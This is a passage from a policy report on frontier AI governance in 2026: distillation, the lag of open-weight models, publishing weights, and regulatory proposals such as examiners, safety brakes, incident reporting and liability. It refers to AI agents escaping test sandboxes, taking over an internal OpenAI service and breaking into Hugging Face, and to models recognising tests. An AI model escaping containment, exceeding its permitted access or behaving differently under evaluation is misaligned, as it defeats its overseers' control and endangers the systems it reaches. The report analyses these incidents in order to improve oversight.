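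Chinese officials had already defended distillation in July, when US Commerce Department officials raised it at meetings in Chengdu. According to a US official familiar with the talks, the Chinese officials called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. They are right that distillation is standard, and it isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it through their terms of use, so the dispute is largely about when large-scale, disguised violations of those terms become theft.

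The same US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. According to The Decoder, K3's weak hacking results support the accusation. One possible explanation is that Fable's filters block many hacking answers, so a model trained on its answers could gain its general skills without its hacking skills. If so, attached safeguards can limit what a competitor learns from a model as well as what an ordinary customer gets from it.

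The timing casts some doubt on this explanation, because Moonshot had little time to collect Fable 5's answers and train K3 on them. Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was unavailable for part of that month, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. The last stages of training can be quick, however. Moonshot's models then improved greatly at hacking in about three months. Moonshot attributes this to its own training data and tasks, but hasn't disclosed where all that data came from. Distillation probably helped Chinese developers, but the public evidence doesn't support a confident estimate of how much.

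Kratsios has argued that distilled models may not keep their abilities as developers get better at detecting distillation. An article in Just Security, however, argues that companies' own defences won't deter Chinese laboratories and calls for government action.

### How long a head start lasts

The time it takes open-weight models to catch up limits how long restrictions on closed models can prevent misuse. Suppose a closed model's filters reliably block help with some kind of attack. Once an open-weight model can give the same help, attackers can use it instead, and the filters no longer do much to prevent that attack. Vetting the closed model's customers delays misuse for about as long.

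*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones on an index that combines many tests. For each open-weight release, it counts the days since the release of the first public closed model that scored at least as well. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

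Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026 on its own index of general ability. For hacking, Epoch's figure from October is six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3 (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). UK AISI estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and its December results suggest that the lag has stayed about the same.

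Some of the variation comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure may be more accurate. The lag is also measured from the closed model's public release, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Defenders who get early access therefore have somewhat longer to prepare than these figures suggest.

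Open-weight models keep getting more capable, so the risk can grow even if their lag stays the same. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, but not to the general public. About five months later, anyone could download a model with comparable results on UK AISI's three new networks.

How useful those months are depends on what defenders do with them. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, looked at security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore need to get fixes onto people's computers quickly, as well as find and repair flaws quickly.

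Price won't deter attackers for long either. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's earlier models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Anthropic's models.

### The argument over publishing weights

Published weights let people study and use a model without the developer's permission. Some safety research, including work by UK AISI's researchers, needs direct access to the weights. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own computers and keep its data there, and the developer can't later change or withdraw the model. This independence benefits honest users, but it also means the model's safeguards don't last.

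Open weights also help people whom large companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for te reo Māori, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on a phone with no signal. These examples are of little help in deciding whether to publish the strongest models, since a program small enough to fit on a phone is unlikely to help anyone break into a company's computer systems.

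The competition argument does apply to strong models. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model in September scored three points below the leading closed model on one index and cost 60% as much. American companies benefit too. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent US developers now build products on Chinese open-weight models. Without strong open-weight models, customers would depend on a few companies that could raise prices or cut off access.

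Supporters add that defenders against hacking need strong models too. Moonshot gives the example of teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Lambert (2026) takes up the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after "Black October", a rush of critical software flaws disclosed that month. Lambert thinks AI's cyber risks had begun to materialise, but sees the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, because more people were joining the effort to fix the problems. The disclosures don't show how much of the problem came from open-weight models.

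The case against publishing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after publication, the developer can't take the weights back. A developer that waits six months can still publish then, with better tests and more flaws repaired. This matters most when a developer is unsure what its model can do, for instance because of weak tests or evaluation awareness.

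Waiting also has drawbacks, though, and one developer's restraint achieves little if a competitor publishes an equally capable model anyway. The fact that publication can't be undone is a strong argument against releasing the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, but a much weaker one when several such models are already public.

Outsiders also learn less from published weights than supporters sometimes suggest. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable open releases it examined included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Outsiders can retrain such a model and probe it for dangerous knowledge, but they can't easily check what its developer removed.

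### What regulators can still reach

Before a model is published, regulators have the same powers over its developer as over any other developer. Stronger proposals would set conditions on irreversible releases. According to Mozilla, US policymakers debated banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

After publication, controls are easiest to apply through the companies that run the model for others. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, far more memory than a home computer has, so most people who want to use the model will pay a host. A host can filter the model's inputs and outputs, keep logs and close accounts, which restores much of the control the developer gave up. But users can move to a less careful host, perhaps in another country.

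Licences can bind some of the same companies. TechInformed reports that K3's licence requires certain businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. These conditions don't apply to a company that uses the model only internally, and a criminal would ignore them.

Computing providers can cut off a customer whom the police or a security agency identifies. Their billing records are less useful for detecting the retraining of a published model than for detecting a large training run, because retraining may take so few chips that it looks like ordinary business.

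Governments can also pressure a foreign developer. The US has considered adding Chinese AI companies to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively cut off American access without a licence, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that such listings and sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that crosses into theft. These measures could deter the next release or distillation campaign, and limits on chip exports make both more expensive, but they can't remove a model from computers that already have it.

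Using a copied model to break into a system or defraud someone is still a crime, even if the model's safeguards have been removed. But the police have to identify the attacker, and when the attacker runs a private copy, the developer has no user account to search, so investigators have to work from the evidence on the victim's computers.

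## How could the gaps be closed, and what are the objections?

Most of the main proposals of 2026 would give outsiders more power to inspect frontier models, and some would let a government stop a model. Inspectors who could see a company's internal tests and order it to halt them would have had the best chance of preventing some of the summer's break-ins. Compulsory testing before release would probably have done less, because the models broke into real systems during tests. None of these proposals had become US federal law by early December.

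### Ten gaps

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee organised its November report around ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The US federal government has many of the same gaps. The EU's AI Act already fills some of them on paper, including those in access to models, incident reporting and the power to withdraw a model.

| Gap in the UK | A measure that could address it |
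|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | A government scale of hazard levels |
| No legal power to get access to models | Government examiners with a right of entry |
| No independent check on safety claims | Compulsory outside audits |
| Too few controls on internal use, training and containment | Inspection during development, and limits on automated AI research |
| No safety evidence required before release | Compulsory government testing |
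| No compulsory incident reporting | Reports within 72 hours |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | Authority to block a release or cut off computing power |
| Too few safeguards for irreversible releases | Stricter tests before a developer publishes weights |
| Inadequate liability and redress | A legal duty to prevent harm |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation and a safe way to report |

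The committee doubts that any single approach would be enough. It thinks the UK may need targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It also wants the government, answerable to Parliament, to decide which risks society should accept, a decision developers now largely make themselves.

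### Who decides what is dangerous?

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would create a common hazard scale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. They would have six months to publish the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories.

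Such a scale could have ruled out the conditions behind Anthropic's four incidents. For example, the agencies could require an offline sandbox, a network check before each test and live monitoring for any model with strong hacking skills. But a model is harder to classify than a nuclear site, because officials can measure a site's radioactive material but have to infer a model's hazard level from tests that the model may recognise. The right level could also change when someone gives the model better tools.

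Six months also looks short. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and found that its most important requirements rely on things that don't exist yet, including methods for evaluating severe risks, ways to measure loss of control, and enough certified assessors. The institute expects these to take several years to build. The agencies could publish a rough scale sooner and revise it, but until then some developers would have too few safeguards and others would pay for ones they didn't need.

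### Examiners inside the companies

Under the same American proposal, federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as supervisors do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check during development that each model's safeguards matched its hazard level. Their authority would cover only national security, not content moderation or business decisions.

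Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, raised a similar idea on 30 November. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, published the transcript (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). One of Burnham's four principles is that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks. Anthropic can end METR's access, but a company couldn't dismiss examiners who had a legal right to be there.

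Examiners might have helped at OpenAI, where an internal team saw some of the agents' escapes in May and staff let a test continue after an alert in June. An examiner with no stake in finishing the test might have wanted it stopped. But the proposal gives examiners no explicit power to halt anything, so they might have had to persuade the same staff. Neither Anthropic nor its testing vendor knew that the internet connection was open, and an examiner would have had to check the vendor's network to find it.

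Proposals also differ on who should employ the examiners. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), an advocacy group, wants government examiners to check each developer against binding federal standards. Accredited private firms would help later, once there was a market of them that could resist pressure to serve the companies they check. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, would have licensed outside assessors judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks are adequate. That would be stricter than the Illinois audits, which mainly check whether a company follows the framework it wrote.

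According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the House bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the developers. That is a useful precaution, but the reports would reveal lenient audits only after they had happened. ARI's plan looks safer if the government can find enough examiners.

### Testing before release

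Microsoft called for compulsory government testing in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026). Developers would test their own models, qualified outsiders would assess them independently, and a government would test the most advanced ones before release. The results would inform decisions about whether a model could be released and with what safeguards. Microsoft has a commercial interest in such testing because it sells access to frontier models and builds products on them, and customers may trust a model more if a government has tested it.

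A release test would have done little to prevent the summer's break-ins. OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the model might never have reached a government tester. Government testing isn't automatically safe either, since the UK AI Security Institute had an incident during its own test of Mythos 5. If more agencies test hacking skills with the filters off, they will need strict containment rules.

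In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI, Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups (2026) asked for more examination of models before companies deploy them internally, as well as before release. Such a rule could have covered OpenAI's research model. But nobody can fully examine a model without running it, so the first tests would still depend on a working sandbox.

Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, because no government can recall them. The committee wants stronger safeguards for these releases. A good test would include retraining the model first, since anyone who downloads the weights can do the same. But British or American rules might not reach the Chinese developers who publish the strongest open-weight models.

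### Checks on customers and a brake on agents

Banks must identify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. Microsoft wants similar "Know Your Customer" checks for anyone who obtains enough computing power to train a frontier model, or special access to a model's dangerous abilities. Providers would identify the customer and whoever ultimately controls the access, then watch for signs of a stolen account or serious misuse.

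These checks wouldn't have prevented the break-ins, which involved no customers. They might have shortened the contractors' breach at Anthropic in April. They could also help against distillation, because a developer that knew who controlled each account might notice that one company controlled thousands of them. A determined company could still hide its identity by using resellers.

Microsoft also proposes giving every AI agent its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. Software outside the model would enforce those limits and keep records that others could verify. The most consequential systems would also have an externally controlled "safety brake" that could pause, isolate or shut down an agent. Microsoft sells identity and security software, so it could profit from such rules, but limiting permissions is standard advice in computer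 security.

A brake works only if someone notices the problem and decides to use the brake. OpenAI didn't detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so a brake alone wouldn't have stopped it. The better opportunity came earlier, between the alert on 27 June and the company's decision in early July to resume hacking tests. A brake controlled by the same staff might have made no difference, but an outside examiner with authority to use it could have stopped the tests. The brake would also have to run on systems the agents couldn't reach.

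### Reporting incidents and stopping models

The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in an earlier House draft. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill has four separate definitions of a critical incident, three of which require no actual harm. This improves on the state laws, which mostly require harm.

If the bill's definitions had covered the agents' takeover of OpenAI's internal service, and OpenAI had discovered it on 5 July, the report would have been due on 8 July. The agents' second escape began that day, so even a prompt report would have left a regulator very little time to act.

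Reports are more useful if the regulator can act on them. The commentary criticizes the FRONTIER Act because it would let officials see a lot but act only on large events. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Senate negotiators wanted to go further and let the government block unsafe models.

A power to block releases doesn't cover models that a company keeps internal. Microsoft proposes a wider set of measures that legislators would authorise in advance. Officials would start by demanding information, tests, monitoring or extra safeguards. If the danger justified it, they could restrict the company's access to computing power or allow stronger public control. Microsoft also wants limits on AI systems that do AI research, which would tighten as the systems become more capable and work with less human direction.

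Cutting off computing power is the most powerful option because it could stop an internal model. But an order that covered all of a company's chips would also disrupt its customers and its safety research. Officials could limit the damage by targeting one model, but they would then need to verify which chips were running it.

### Liability and whistleblowers

Liability gives companies a financial reason to prevent harm that regulators haven't thought of. Under the duty of care in the Senate draft, a court would probably ask whether a developer had taken reasonable precautions, and a developer that left a hacking test unmonitored for many hours would struggle to show that it had.

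The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), objects that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. It wants whoever can best prevent a harm to be responsible for it. This wouldn't always be the developer. For example, a shop can limit the refunds its agent gives, but it can't retrain a model that tends to break out of sandboxes.

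*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* includes liability for AI in high-risk military and intelligence work. Companies could face penalties if they knowingly concealed serious risks, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented their systems. According to the framework, legal protections written for traditional weapons can currently shield AI companies from liability even for risks they should have anticipated.

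Liability works less well for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $50 million. Most of the 2026 incidents, by contrast, did too little damage to make lawsuits a strong deterrent. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* adds that following federal rules shouldn't protect a company from state liability claims. Otherwise a company would have little legal reason to do more than the rules require.

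Better protection for whistleblowers could reveal problems sooner. On 13 October the Commons committee heard former OpenAI and Anthropic employees explain why they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). An employee who can safely contact a regulator could report a problem while a test is still running, instead of describing it to Parliament from memory after resigning. Such protection might have allowed the warnings from May at OpenAI to reach someone outside the company.

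### Federal law or state law?

Members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). On 10 September, Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. In October Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles that calls for mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). By December Senator Elissa Slotkin, also a Democrat, was complaining that the Republicans "had their shot and they did absolutely nothing" (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for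 Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*).

One of the main disputes is over preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws. The Senate draft that Stan describes would do this. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) supports preemption on behalf of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, arguing that the United States has learned from other digital technologies that a patchwork of state rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating.

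The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small. The three laws are nearly alike, so a developer can reuse much of its compliance work. Costs would rise if many more states passed laws, or if the laws' definitions began to differ.

ARI and its co-signatories want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and they warn Congress against replacing strong state laws with weaker federal standards. ARI's own plan would accept federal preemption of state laws on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but only once a strong federal system was in operation. States could still legislate on everything else. Those three subjects make up most of what the state frontier laws cover, so even this narrow preemption could eventually displace much of those laws.

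Whether preemption is worth accepting depends on what the federal law would do. California, New York and Illinois can't block a dangerous model, so a federal law that gave the government that power could be stronger than all three states' laws, even if it overrode them. If the federal law required only disclosure, developers would have a single set of paperwork, but preemption could end the audits that Illinois requires.

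### Would the new rules work?

The American Enterprise Institute defends transparency rules because AI changes faster than legislators can write detailed instructions. A law that specified today's best filter could soon force companies to use an outdated one. But the failures of 2026 included an open internet connection and tests that nobody was watching, and a requirement to check the network and monitor tests wouldn't go out of date quickly. Legislators could also set the goal and let an agency update the technical details.

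Disclosure rules also depend on what each company promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that new legislation increasingly treats companies' own frameworks as a way to hold them accountable.

A more serious objection is that testing is immature. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) also argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of today's tests. A government could use tests only to block models that fail, and rely on containment and monitoring for the rest. But the public or the developer could still treat a pass as a guarantee of safety.

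Staffing could be just as difficult. METR used the equivalent of 2.5 full-time people for eleven weeks to study mainly one question at one company. Placing ten permanent examiners at each of five developers would take 50 people, more than the 36 in the EU unit that evaluates models. Microsoft argues that governments can build on the industry's existing standards and practices, as long as officials keep the final decisions. That would save time but give the companies more influence over how officials judge them. A fee on large developers, like the one New York will charge, could pay for more staff, but it wouldn't increase the number of qualified experts.

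Regulation can also help the companies that are already ahead. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.02% for one that takes in $50 billion. The usual remedy is to exempt smaller companies, and the FRONTIER Act's outside assessments apply only to "very large" developers. But a small company can train a dangerous model, so these exemptions could leave dangerous models uncovered. A better compromise might be to base containment rules on what a model can do and the amount of paperwork on the company's size.

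National rules also stop at the border, so Britain can't inspect a laboratory in California or Hangzhou without cooperation. Burnham wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to start agreeing on common principles, and the Commons committee is taking evidence on a global convention. Microsoft proposes that governments recognise one another's tests where the methods are equivalent, which would save developers from repeating them. Countries could begin with incident reports and shared emergency contacts, which are easier to agree on than a right to inspect.

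### Slowing development

All these measures take time to build, which is the main argument for slowing AI development. In a letter that Burnham read from on 30 November, the UK AI Security Institute warned that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, though the institute called this highly uncertain. Slotkin's proposal, which is much more drastic than most, is an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres, along with a halt to chip sales to China.

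Developers have begun to discuss slowing down too. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has written an essay on pacing the frontier. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI supports combining collective action among developers with government measures so that safety keeps up with what models can do, and promises concrete proposals soon. Both companies would gain from rules that slowed their competitors, and rivals that agreed to slow down together might violate competition law. These are good reasons for a government to set the terms.

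The case for slowing AI development is strongest for work that can't be rushed. A developer probably needs at least two years to reach the highest level of security against theft. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, so two years of security work would now span as much progress as four years did at the old pace. Returning to that pace would halve the progress made during the security work.

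However, slowing down would delay medical and scientific benefits. OpenAI argues that rapid advances now give cyber defenders a temporary advantage they should use quickly. That advantage would shrink if the best closed models stopped improving while open-weight models caught up.

The other main objection is that rivals would keep developing AI during a pause. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are on average about four months behind the best closed ones. If the US paused alone and Chinese developers kept their pace, they could catch up in about that time. But if they depend heavily on distilling American models, an American pause would slow them too, as would cutting off their supply of chips.

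Neither the American nor the Chinese leader has publicly shown much interest in a joint slowdown. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump played down warnings about AI and stressed that America was leading China. Responding to Amodei's essay, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Guo did not offer to slow down, though he did not refuse to negotiate.

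Any agreement would also need a way to catch cheating. Inspectors can see whether a company is building a data centre, so that part of Slotkin's pause would be easier to verify than a ban on training, which would need monitoring that today's chips can't reliably provide. But a pause on construction would only slow development, because algorithms keep improving. At the recent pace, developers could get nearly three times as much out of their existing chips after a year without any new data centres.
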